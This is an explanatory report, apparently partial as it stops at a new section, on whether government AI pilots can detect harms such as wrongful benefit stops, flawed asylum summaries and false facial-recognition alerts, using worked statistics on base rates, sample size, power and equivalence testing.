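# Whether government AI pilot evaluations detect safety failures before systems scale

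## What a government AI pilot is and what it means for one to detect a failure

In a government AI pilot, a public body uses an automated system on a limited number of real cases to help decide whether to use it more widely. A welfare agency might run a fraud-scoring tool on one region's claims for three months, or a police force might set up face-matching cameras on a few shopping streets. Officials then write an evaluation and, in principle, use it to decide whether to expand, change or drop the system. Rollout means expanding a piloted system to all or most of the cases its owners intend it for.

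Governments run pilots partly to catch problems while they affect few people. This report is about safety failures, which are errors or side effects of a system that harm the people officials use it on, such as a wrongly stopped payment or a wrongful police stop. Failing to save staff time is not a safety failure, and an evaluation can be good at detecting that problem but very bad at detecting safety failures.

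### From proof of concept to rollout

A pilot usually follows a proof of concept, a cheap experiment to see whether the technology works at all. *AI transition stages and dimensions*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, illustrates the sequence with a tool that summarises long policy documents. In the proof of concept, an agency builds the tool and tries it on historical case files, expecting some failures. In the pilot, a small group of policy officers in one division uses it on real but redacted documents and gives feedback on accuracy and usability. In "production", the Australian term for rollout, the whole agency uses it, and failures must be rare.

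The agency suggests measuring technical feasibility and functional performance in the proof of concept, then user satisfaction, feedback and the effect on business operations in the pilot. In most of the systems discussed below, the user is a member of staff, not the person whose case is being handled. A department that measured only these things could count errors on old or synthetic data, then ask its staff how they liked the tool, without ever counting the errors it made in real cases.

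Officials also use the word "pilot" loosely. In *Trying It Out*, a review of British policy pilots for the Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) found "pilots" of policies that ministers had fixed from the outset, and wanted to reserve the word for rigorous early evaluations of policies still open to change. This report uses a wider definition that includes trials with weak evaluations, because the strength of the evaluation is in question.

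The UK government's current approach is called "scan, pilot, scale" and comes from its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025. Scanning means matching what AI can do to the problems departments have. Piloting means building prototypes or buying them quickly, evaluating them robustly and publishing the results, with light financial controls that tighten as the investment grows. Scaling means choosing the successful pilots and extending them across organisations, up to national level, with central funding. The government's response to the plan accepted the recommendations for all three steps. In *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), the Government Digital Service reported that departments could pilot AI well enough, but that scaling was slow and resource-intensive, and that central effort would shift to a smaller number of large projects. If that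 shift happens, each decision to expand will affect more people, and a missed failure will do more harm.

The department that wants the system normally runs both the proof of concept and the pilot, sometimes with a supplier or a central digital team, and often evaluates them too. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit of researchers, statisticians and economists inside the Department for Business and Trade that evaluates the department's own tools. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) recommends a "formative" evaluation during a pilot, to improve the system and inform the next decision, and a "summative" evaluation of its overall impact at full rollout. It also encourages randomised trials wherever feasible, including in pilots. Still, in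 the standard sequence, the most thorough study of impact comes when most of the people it concerns are already subject to the system.

*Whitehall and AI* (Aiyar-Majeed and Gill, Institute for Government, 2024) found it unclear who would evaluate AI pilots and decide whether to expand them. Both tasks now fall mostly to the department itself. Digital spending above set thresholds needed central approval until those controls ended on 1 April 2026. According to the UK government's *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), the Treasury now approves only spending that exceeds a department's delegated limit or that the Treasury considers novel, contentious or likely to have repercussions elsewhere. For an ordinary project, then, one department can run the pilot, evaluate it and approve the rollout.

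### Four kinds of system

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists uses of AI by public bodies, from medical imaging to drafting emails. Four kinds of system matter most here because their mistakes affect identifiable people.

A risk score is a number that software assigns to each case to show how likely it is to involve, say, fraud. Staff investigate the cases that score above a threshold, and an honest claimant can lose income in the meantime. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payments automatically on claims that its fraud detector flagged, but later stopped, according to the Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*.

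Face matching compares a face on camera with the faces on a list of wanted people and reports a match when two are similar enough. The typical harm is that police stop the wrong person. This risk may differ by group, as Aiyar-Majeed and Gill mention a facial recognition tool that makes more mistakes with Black faces.

Data matching compares records that different public bodies hold on the same person, such as the earnings a claimant declared and the earnings an employer reported to the tax authority. A fixed rule turns a discrepancy into a query, a debt or a stopped payment. Data matching often involves no machine learning, but this report includes it because a pilot can miss its errors in the same ways, and the harm can be severe, such as a demand to repay money that the person never owed.

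Finally, language models summarise documents, search them or answer questions. The main risk is that they leave out something important. A caseworker who relies on a summary may refuse an asylum claim without having read the decisive passage. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete.

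### How a fairly accurate flag can be wrong about most people

Suppose a hypothetical benefit program receives 1,000 claims. In 50 of them, the claimant is paid money they aren't entitled to, through fraud or honest mistake. The other 950 are correct. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that have the problem officials are looking for, is therefore 5%. The agency runs a risk score on every claim, which flags 80% of the incorrect claims and 10% of the correct ones.

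| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. A false positive is a case the system flags wrongly; a false negative is a case it should have flagged and did not. The system sorted 895 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 89.5% accuracy. Yet 95 of the 135 flagged claims, or 70%, were correct. Nothing has to malfunction for this to happen. Correct claims outnumber incorrect ones by nineteen to one, and a small slice of the large group is bigger than a large slice of the small one. (Accuracy is a poor guide in any case: a system that flagged nobody would score 95%.)

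The general rule needs three numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of incorrect claims that the system flags and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

which here comes to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. Keep the same software and change only the place. Where 20% of claims are incorrect, it produces 160 true positives and 80 false ones, and only a third of its flags are wrong. Where 1% are incorrect, it produces 8 true positives and 99 false ones, and 93% are wrong. An agency that pilots a fraud score in an area it chose for its high fraud rate will therefore see a better tool than the rest of the country gets.

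Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more incorrect claims. If a stricter setting flags 30 of the incorrect claims and 38 of the correct ones, wrong flags fall from 95 to 38, but missed incorrect claims double from 10 to 20. More than half of the flags are still wrong.

The score is still useful, because investigators would find about 7 incorrect claims if they picked 135 at random, and they find 40 with the score. The same results let the agency say that the tool is six times better than chance and a claimant's lawyer say that seven in ten of its flags are wrong. Whether the 95 false positives are safety failures depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. If an official looks at the file briefly and closes it, the claimant may lose nothing. If the payment stops automatically, the system has harmed up to 95 people. In child protection, false negatives may matter more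 than false positives, since a false negative can be a child whom nobody visits.

### Five conditions for detection

To detect a safety failure, in the sense used from here on, a pilot has to meet five conditions, all of them together:

1. The failure occurs among the pilot's cases.
2. Something records it.
3. There are enough cases to tell it from chance.
4. The system rolled out is the one tested.
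5. Someone with authority acts on the finding.

Suppose the hypothetical risk score treats irregular earnings as a sign of fraud, and so flags honest self-employed people too often. If the agency pilots it in a district with hardly any self-employed claimants, this fault will rarely occur and the evaluation will not detect it.

If the fault does arise, it must leave evidence that evaluators can find. When a claimant's payment stops and they give up instead of appealing, the stopped payment may appear in the figures as a saving. Evaluators will also miss the 10 false negatives among the 865 unflagged claims unless someone checks a sample of those claims.

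A high flag rate in a small group can also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot includes ten self-employed people with correct claims and flags three of them. At the general rate of 10%, one would expect one flag, but three or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The result is therefore only suggestive, particularly if the evaluator has also looked at a dozen other groups, because a result that unusual will quite often appear in one of them.

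Even a sound finding applies only to the system tested. If the supplier retrains the model after the pilot, or the agency lowers the threshold to get more flags, the table above no longer describes what claimants face. Under the government's evaluation guidance, evaluators should therefore specify which AI model they used and be open about whether the results will hold at scale.

Under the fifth condition, a pilot does not count as detecting a failure if a minister ignores the result, even if the evaluator did everything right. This can seem harsh, since the pilot succeeded as research, but the reason for testing before a rollout is to spare people harm, and a finding can't do that unless someone acts on it. The risk is practical, as the National Audit Office lists "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls.

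All five conditions must hold together, so moderate weakness in each makes for a large weakness overall. If each held in four pilots out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about one pilot in three. In real pilots the conditions are probably not independent, since a department careful about one is likely to be careful about the rest. The rest of the report covers the conditions in turn, starting with the number of cases.

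### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can examine only the evaluations that governments publish or that someone leaks. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about its evaluation of AI pilots in asylum processing. It found that the department could lawfully withhold the information because it related to policy formulation and because others had supplied it in confidence. Central government bodies must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, yet by early 2025 the register held just 33, a figure that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

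The cases that come to light are also unrepresentative. Lawsuits and inquiries document the pilots of systems that went on to harm thousands of people, while a pilot that exposes a fault and leads officials to drop the system may leave no public record. The Independent reported in January 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including two it had recently presented as examples of AI's potential. The Guardian uncovered this through freedom of information requests, and Tech Monitor gave the reasons only as problems of scalability, reliability and testing. Officials may have spotted a danger to claimants, or the tools may just not have worked very well. Most AI projects end early anyway, with about 80% never reaching production, according to research cited in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context and principles*.

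The public record can mislead readers about how often pilots miss faults. Suppose 100 pilots each test a system with a serious fault. In 70 of them, officials find the fault and quietly stop; in the other 30, they miss it. If 15 of the 30 misses become public scandals and only 5 of the 70 detections are published, a reader sees 20 cases, 15 of them failures, and concludes that pilots miss faults 75% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The public record can also make pilots look better than they are, because departments have reason to publish flattering evaluations and undiscovered harms go unrecorded.

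Published cases cannot establish how often pilots fail, but they can show whether a particular pilot could have revealed a particular harm. Readers can work this out from the pilot's sample, measures and comparison group, regardless of how the case became public.

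## How many cases a pilot needs to reveal a rare harm

A single case is enough to reveal some harms. In February 2024, London police using live facial recognition cameras mistook Shaun Thompson for someone on their watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them several identity documents, the South West Londoner reported.

Other harms can be detected only as a higher rate of errors. Caseworkers wrongly refuse some asylum claims with or without software, so one wrong refusal during a pilot is hardly evidence against the tool. An evaluator has to show that there were more wrong refusals than there would have been without it, which takes many more cases. But even a harm that is obvious from a single case has to occur during the pilot to be noticed, and the number of cases needed to make that likely is easy to calculate.

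### When a pilot finds no harm at all

Suppose a system harms a proportion *p* of the people whose cases it handles, independently from one case to the next. The chance that one case passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen *n* cases and no harm knows that *p* is probably small, but wants to know how large it could still be. The usual answer is the 95% upper limit, the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

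(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a harm that doesn't appear in 100 cases could still have a true rate as high as 3%. By the same rule, a pilot needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance that a harm affecting one person in 1,000 will appear at least once.

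Staff in the Home Office's pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews logged 334 cases. If a harm occurs in one in 1,000 cases, a sample of that size has only a 28% chance of including it (1 − 0.999³³⁴ = 0.28), and finding no harm would rule out only rates above about 0.9%. The table compares this with other sample sizes. Its last column applies the upper limit on the harm rate to a backlog of 90,000 cases, a round number for illustration.

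| Cases in the pilot | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 harm appears at least once | Upper limit on the rate if no harm appears | People harmed at that rate in 90,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 5.8% | 5,200 |
| 334 | 28% | 0.9% | 800 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 270 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 90 |

A harm that occurs in one in 1,000 cases would affect about 90 people in the backlog, and the pilot would probably have missed it. The pilot could also have missed a harm affecting 800 people, though that would be unlikely.

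Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that someone examines every case and recognises every harm. If staff notice only half of the harms, the pilot needs 6,000 cases instead of 3,000. If officials would dismiss one bad case as a fluke and act only on a second, it needs about 4,700 for a 95% chance of seeing two. The *n* in the formula is the number of cases that someone checked for the harm, which may be far smaller than the number in the pilot. The Home Office had the quality of a "dip-sample" of decisions assessed by reviewers, who attributed none of the faults they found to the tool. The published evaluation doesn't give the size of that sample, but if it was 50, the first row of the table applies.

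### When the harm already happens without the system

When wrong decisions occur even without the system, the evaluator compares the error rates of a group with the system and a group without it. These rates will differ a little by chance. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the system had no effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

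Let *p*₁ be the error rate without the system and *p*₂ the error rate with it. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the two error rates will vary by chance. The denominator matters most because it squares the difference between the rates, so halving the effect a study has to detect roughly quadruples the cases it needs.

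Suppose a tool raises the rate of wrong decisions from 5% to 7%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases per group and 4,400 in all. In a backlog of 90,000 cases, this increase would mean 1,800 additional wrong decisions.

| Wrong decisions rise from 5% to | Cases needed per group | Cases needed per group to see the same rise in a tenth of the caseload |
|---|---|---|
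| 6% | 8,200 | 82,000 |
| 7% | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 430 | 4,300 |
| 15% | 140 | 1,400 |

The last column is for a harm that falls on a minority, such as claimants who speak a particular language. If they make up a tenth of the caseload, an ordinary intake of 2,200 cases includes only 220 of them, so the evaluator needs 22,000 cases per group to get enough. Showing that errors rose among these claimants and not among everybody else takes about 24,000 per group. The evaluator needs fewer cases if they deliberately recruit from the minority until there are 2,200 in each group, but then someone has to decide before the pilot which minorities to worry about.

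The asylum pilot had 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without. If reviewers had checked every decision, the pilot would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the rate would have had to reach at least 13%. The Home Office acknowledged part of this problem, saying numbers were "too small" to test fully for different outcomes across all claimant characteristics.

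But the same pilot was large enough to measure the tool's main benefit. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes less with a summary. Even if review times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, about 48 cases per group would be enough to detect that saving, compared with 2,200 for the rise in wrong decisions. Every case adds information about review time, but most cases contain no wrong decision. A pilot of a few hundred cases will therefore tend to produce strong evidence of time savings and almost none about rare harm, even if the evaluators care equally about both.

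### Eight of ten false alerts

Live facial recognition produces very large samples, but they can still contain very few errors. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025), from London's Metropolitan Police, covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that period, the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. At that rate, a trial that scanned 100,000 faces would have had only a 28% chance of producing even one false alert.

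Eight of the ten people were Black. The force said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the figure disturbing.

Anyone who knows what share of the people scanned were Black can check the claim about significance. With eight of the ten alerts involving Black people, the exact 95% interval for the underlying Black share runs from about 44% to 97%. At the lower limit, eight or more out of ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, eight or fewer would be equally unlikely. The imbalance is therefore statistically significant by the usual standard only if fewer than about 44% of the people scanned were Black.

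At the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black, and the highest share in any borough was about 27%, in Lewisham. If 13.5% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more out of ten would be Black by chance about four times in a million. At 27%, it would happen about once in 1,400 times, and at 40% about once in 80. At 50%, it would happen about 5% of the time, which is not significant on a two-sided test.

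The crowd in front of a camera may differ from the city's population. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) found that police used the cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian or mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the force to stop using the technology, but this finding helps the force's statistical case because it raises the share of Black people one would expect among the errors. That expected share would have to rise a very long way to reach 44% across more than 200 deployments.

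Neither the force's press release nor the BBC's account identifies the test or the baseline behind the claim. The public log, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has columns for location, watchlist size, alerts and estimated faces seen, but none for ethnicity. A researcher could weight the census ethnicity figures for each location by the number of faces scanned there, though people shopping on a high street may not live in the area.

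The force may have used a different baseline, such as the make-up of the watchlist. If the watchlist contains many Black faces, each Black passer-by has more chances of resembling somebody on it, so software that is equally accurate for all groups could still produce an imbalance. That baseline would be fair for judging the software, but passers-by are also affected by the choice of watchlist and location. Based on the public figures, the claim of no significant imbalance looks doubtful for the people scanned, and nobody should rely on it without a stated baseline.

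The force also offered defences besides significance. It called the false alert rate exceptionally low and pointed out that nobody was arrested on a false alert, that officers did not stop four of the ten people, and that they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. It also cited independent testing that showed consistent performance across demographic groups. These are good reasons to think that the total harm from false alerts was small that year, but they do not establish how that harm was distributed.

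Ten false alerts would usually be too few to detect even a threefold racial disparity, so "not significant" would be poor reassurance even if it were correct. Suppose a quarter of the people scanned were Black and the system falsely flagged them at three times the rate of everyone else. Half of all false alerts would then involve Black people. With ten alerts, the result would be significant only if six or more involved Black people, which would happen 38% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, the force would need about 70 false alerts, which would take seven years at the 2024–25 pace.

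### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if the system made no difference. In a small study, nearly any result is consistent with no difference, so a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that there is a large one the study was too small to detect.

It is easy to slip from finding no effect to claiming there is none. The Home Office says in the summary of its evaluation that the asylum tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but in the conclusion it says that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality". Even if reviewers had checked every case and found exactly 5% of decisions wrong in both groups, with 334 and 95 cases the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about four percentage points fewer wrong decisions to four points more. In a backlog of 90,000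 cases, an increase of four points would mean 3,600 more wrong decisions.

Laboratory tests have the same weakness when errors are rare. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the Metropolitan Police's software, found "no statistical significance between demographic performance" at certain settings, Computer Weekly reported. A stricter threshold protects innocent people from false matches, but it also gives testers fewer false matches to compare, so a disparity can stop being statistically significant just because there is too little data. With 10,000 reference images, the software falsely matched one person in 6,000, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. At that rate, testers would need about 420,000 people to get 70 false matches. They can lower the threshold to get more errors, but the results then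 apply to a setting the police may not use.

A policing experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, shows how a weak study can come to look like a negative finding. The city's police department tried out predictive maps in 2012, and RAND, a research institute, published its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* in 2014. Analysts used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to estimate the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month, and coloured the squares with a chance of 40% or more. That technology is now old, but the experiment was better designed than most pilots. The department paired six districts by crime level and randomly assigned three to use the maps. The other three sent officers on overtime to places where crimes had recently clustered.

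After seven months, property crime had fallen by about 40 offences per district with the maps and 24 without, compared with the same months a year earlier. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the 95% interval ran from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more, or from a fall of about a third to a rise of a quarter. RAND calculated that the tests had power of only 0.1 to 0.3, and that crime in the map districts would have had to fall by 30% for the experiment to detect the effect reliably.

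There were too few districts. Each had around 50 property crimes a month, but crimes in one district share the same commanders, patrols and local conditions, so counting each crime as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence. A benefits pilot that compares two offices has the same problem, even if it handles thousands of claims.

The police also delivered the programme unevenly. Monthly planning meetings meant to keep the districts' tactics alike never took place, and overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to just over 400 in the remaining four. In the first four months, crime in two of the map districts fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to their comparison districts. RAND warned against giving this result much weight because it had run many tests and the districts' crime rates had diverged by as much in earlier years. In a study with so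 little statistical power, only large estimates reach significance, so the significant ones are likely to be exaggerated.

RAND listed low power among the possible explanations for the overall result, but elsewhere in the same evaluation it took the lack of significance to mean that the programme "did not reduce property crime". The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing studies, classifies the experiment as "Rigorous; No evidence of an effect". That description is defensible, since the experiment used random assignment and found no evidence of an effect. But an official skimming the catalogue would probably conclude that somebody had tested predictive maps properly and found that they didn't work. If the outcome had been wrongful stops instead of crime, the same entry would have looked like proof that the programme was safe.

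### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test is a statistical procedure for showing that a difference is small. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and assumes the true difference is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For safety, usually only an increase in wrong decisions matters, so the evaluator checks only that the upper end of the interval is below the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

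With a margin of two percentage points, the same asylum group sizes as before, and 5% wrong decisions in both groups, the interval reaches four points, so the pilot fails the equivalence test. The pilot has shown neither that the tool is harmful nor that it is safe enough, so the department can't report the result as reassurance. An ordinary significance test on the same data would have produced "no significant difference". A small sample makes an ordinary test easier to pass and an equivalence test harder, so a department that has to pass an equivalence test has a reason to collect more cases.

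If the true error rate is 5% in both groups, about 1,500 cases per group give an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test. The same chance of ruling out a two-point change in either direction requires about 2,000 per group. With very large samples, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall well within the two-point margin, as a rise from 5% to 5.3% would with 100,000 cases per group.

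Choosing the margin is difficult and requires a judgment that statistics can't provide. Two percentage points of 90,000 cases is 1,800 wrong decisions, and someone has to decide whether the time saved justifies that many. Officials may be reluctant to put such a figure in writing, but they have to do so before the results come in, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just wide enough to contain it.

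### What a small pilot can support

Officials could reply that small pilots are meant to test feasibility, not to reveal rare harms. A department with a dozen prototypes can't run a 4,400-case trial of each, and most will fail for ordinary reasons long before safety statistics matter. The Home Office said its findings gave only an indication of what a full rollout might look like, and recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages and a full evaluation after deployment.

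There is also an ethical argument for keeping a pilot small, because fewer people are harmed, but it holds only if the department doesn't use the results to justify a rollout. A pilot with a 95% chance of revealing a one-in-1,000 harm will harm three people on average, unless the department keeps the system's output away from real decisions. With 334 cases, the expected number is about 0.33. If the department then expands to 90,000 cases without knowing about the harm, the expected number is 90.

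Within those limits, a small pilot can find frequent faults. A failure that affects one case in ten has a 96% chance of showing up at least once in 30 cases. A small pilot can also show whether staff use the tool and roughly how much time it saves. It can supply what the planners of a larger study need, such as the current rate of wrong decisions (*p*₁ in the formula), which many departments may not know. It can also reveal practical obstacles. In the second phase of the asylum summary pilot, only six of 45 decision-makers answered the survey, so a larger study there should not depend on surveys.

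A small pilot can also put an upper limit on the rate of a rare harm, as long as the department publishes that limit and not just the absence of incidents. If 334 checked cases show no harm, the rate is probably below 0.9%, or 800 people in the backlog. Reporting only the absence of harm makes the system sound safe, while a minister can use the limit to decide how far to expand the pilot. A reasonable next step might be 3,000 cases with the same checks. Going straight to 90,000 would need evidence beyond these 334 cases that the harm is rare.

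## What pilots measure as success

Even with a large sample, evaluators find only the harms they measure. An evaluator who records only the minutes saved on 10,000 cases learns nothing about wrong refusals. Some measures can improve when the system harms people.

| Measure | What happens to it when the system harms someone |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved | Rises if staff save the time by skipping evidence |
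| User satisfaction | Stays the same if users don't notice the error |
| Money saved | Rises if an honest claimant gives up a payment |
| Arrests | Stay the same if police stop the wrong person and let them go |
| Wrong decisions or wrong stops | Rise, provided someone checks |

Money saved can include payments that an agency wrongly stopped. Suppose the agency in the hypothetical benefit program stops payment on all 135 flagged claims, of which 40 are incorrect and 95 are correct, and a fifth of the honest claimants give up without appealing. The agency then records savings on 59 claims, but 19 of those, nearly a third, are correct claims it should have paid. If more honest claimants gave up, the recorded savings would rise and the pilot would look more successful.

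### The asylum pilots of 2024

Asylum caseworkers have to weigh what an applicant said at interview against the Home Office's information about the applicant's country. The department piloted two tools to help with this. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to condense the interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries.

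| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
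| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

Each pilot ran in two decision-making units, with a different pair for each tool. The Home Office chose these units because they were available, and acknowledged that they were not representative of the others. A unit that can spare time for a pilot may be under less pressure than one that can't, and its staff may read transcripts more carefully.

The time-saving figures came from the caseworkers' own logs. The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision. The comparison group for the summary tool had only 15 caseworkers at a time, and the evaluation doesn't mention random assignment, so part of the difference may reflect who was in which group.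 Most of the difference is probably real, because the survey and interviews also pointed to a saving. However, some users reported little benefit because the summaries gave no references to the transcript.

The logs can't show what caseworkers did less of. A 23-minute saving would look the same in the logs whether a summary reminded caseworkers of an interview they had already read or let them skip 15 pages they had never read.

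Few people answered the surveys. Of the 26 who responded after the first phase, 17 (65%) wanted to keep using the summaries and 20 (77%) said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 (42%) thought they contained the right amount of information. The department excluded the six responses from the second phase. Of the 39 people who answered about the search tool, 54% would continue to use it.

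Decision quality was the measure most likely to record harm to applicants. In the dip-sample, reviewers using Calibre, the department's usual quality assurance system, upheld a similar proportion of decisions in each group and attributed none of the faults to the summary tool. But a reviewer would have to compare a summary with the transcript to attribute a fault to it, and the evaluation doesn't report whether reviewers saw the summaries. If they didn't, they couldn't tell whether a caseworker missed a passage because the summary left it out or for some other reason.

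### Why the rejected summaries matter

Specialists rejected 9% of the summaries before any caseworker saw them, and the cases those summaries covered went ahead in the usual way. If the 334 logged cases are the ones whose summaries passed, the specialists read about 367 summaries and rejected about 33.

The specialist team's check protected applicants and produced the most useful safety figure in either pilot. Because the team removed the mistakes it found, the result on decision quality applies to caseworkers using the tool with that check in place.

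Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in five flawed summaries leads to a wrong decision. If the specialists catch every flawed summary, the tool causes no wrong decisions in the pilot. Without the specialists, it makes 9% × 20%, or 1.8%, of all decisions wrong. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases were awaiting an initial decision. Using the tool on all of them without the check would produce about 5,600 flawed summaries and 1,100 wrong decisions. The pilot's finding of no effect would have been correct, but it would not apply without the check, and a larger sample would only have made the department more confident in it.

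The rejected cases may also have been harder than the rest. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, cites research in which language models neglected the middle of long texts and struggled with ambiguity and subtext. If long or ambiguous interviews produced most of the rejected 9%, the pilot measured decision quality mainly on the easier cases.

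The 23-minute saving also excludes the time specialists spent checking the summaries. To find out whether a summary omits something important, a specialist has to read the transcript or search it closely. The tool saves 23 minutes on the 91% of cases whose summaries pass, or about 21 minutes per summary produced. If the check takes longer than that, it cancels the saving, and a department that wants to save time has a strong reason to drop the check. The Home Office said it needed a larger sample and the costs of full deployment before it could assess value for money.

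### Whether the check continues

The Home Office's main defence is that neither tool makes decisions. Asked about error rates, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) added in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer of 20 April, that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods. The figures he gave were the 9% from 2024 and the 23% of users who were "not fully confident" in the summaries that had passed the check. If the 23% comes from the first survey, it represents six people.

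In a second *Asylum* answer, dated 28 April, Norris (2026) said that the summary tool had become operational the day before. Asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, he said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He also cited regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, which cover whether the caseworker considered every supporting document. He said that the search tool had continuing tests by subject experts and an inbox for reporting errors, and that the department was setting out the same approach for summaries.

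The minister did not mention anyone checking each summary before use. That would have been the obvious answer to the question if specialists were still doing it, so the check has probably ended, although he didn't say so outright. The safeguards he listed could still catch some errors, but mostly after a caseworker has read the flawed summary. The pilot did not test whether these safeguards work as well as the check did.

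According to the legal opinion, checking each summary against the full transcript would eliminate most of the time saved, so caseworkers probably rely on the summaries to some extent. This is a good objection but not a conclusive one, because a caseworker could read the transcript once in full, then use the summary instead of rereading it when writing the decision. The pilot's time logs can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the department could have settled the matter by recording which pages caseworkers opened.

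The lawyers also objected that the Home Office had not explained what counted as inaccurate, so a misspelt town and a missing account of torture could both fall within the 9%. The department had not published a benchmark for how accurate a summary needs to be either. They considered its test of decision quality inadequate and wanted it to measure whether summaries included the facts that matter to a claim. They describe the test as a comparison of outcomes between the two groups, which seems to be a misreading, since the reviewers assessed the quality of decisions. Their proposed measure is still better, because a reviewer could apply it to each summary without working out why a decision went wrong.

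The search tool's pilot measured users' confidence instead of accuracy, as the opinion noted. Users said the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. Caseworkers who know a country well can notice a wrong statement, but they can't easily notice an omission without reading the original note. The tool is meant particularly to help new caseworkers, who are the least likely to know what is missing. The expert testing that Norris mentioned could measure accuracy properly, but he gave no results in his answer.

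In June, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) called on the government to suspend both tools. According to the briefing, the department had fully rolled out the search tool in July 2025, and caseworkers do not have to verify either tool's output against the original material. That is compatible with Norris's statement that they must read all the evidence, since they can read a transcript without checking a summary against it line by line. The briefing describes the legal opinion as finding the tools likely unlawful, but the opinion is more conditional. It says that failing to tell applicants about the tools is likely to be unlawful. On several other points, it identifies a significant risk that depends on the department's safeguards.

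### Errors per match and errors per face

The asylum figures have different denominators (9% of summaries, 23% of users and 82% of queries), so comparing them does not show which tool is more reliable. In the Metropolitan Police's first trials of live facial recognition, the choice of denominator made the same system look mostly wrong or almost perfect.

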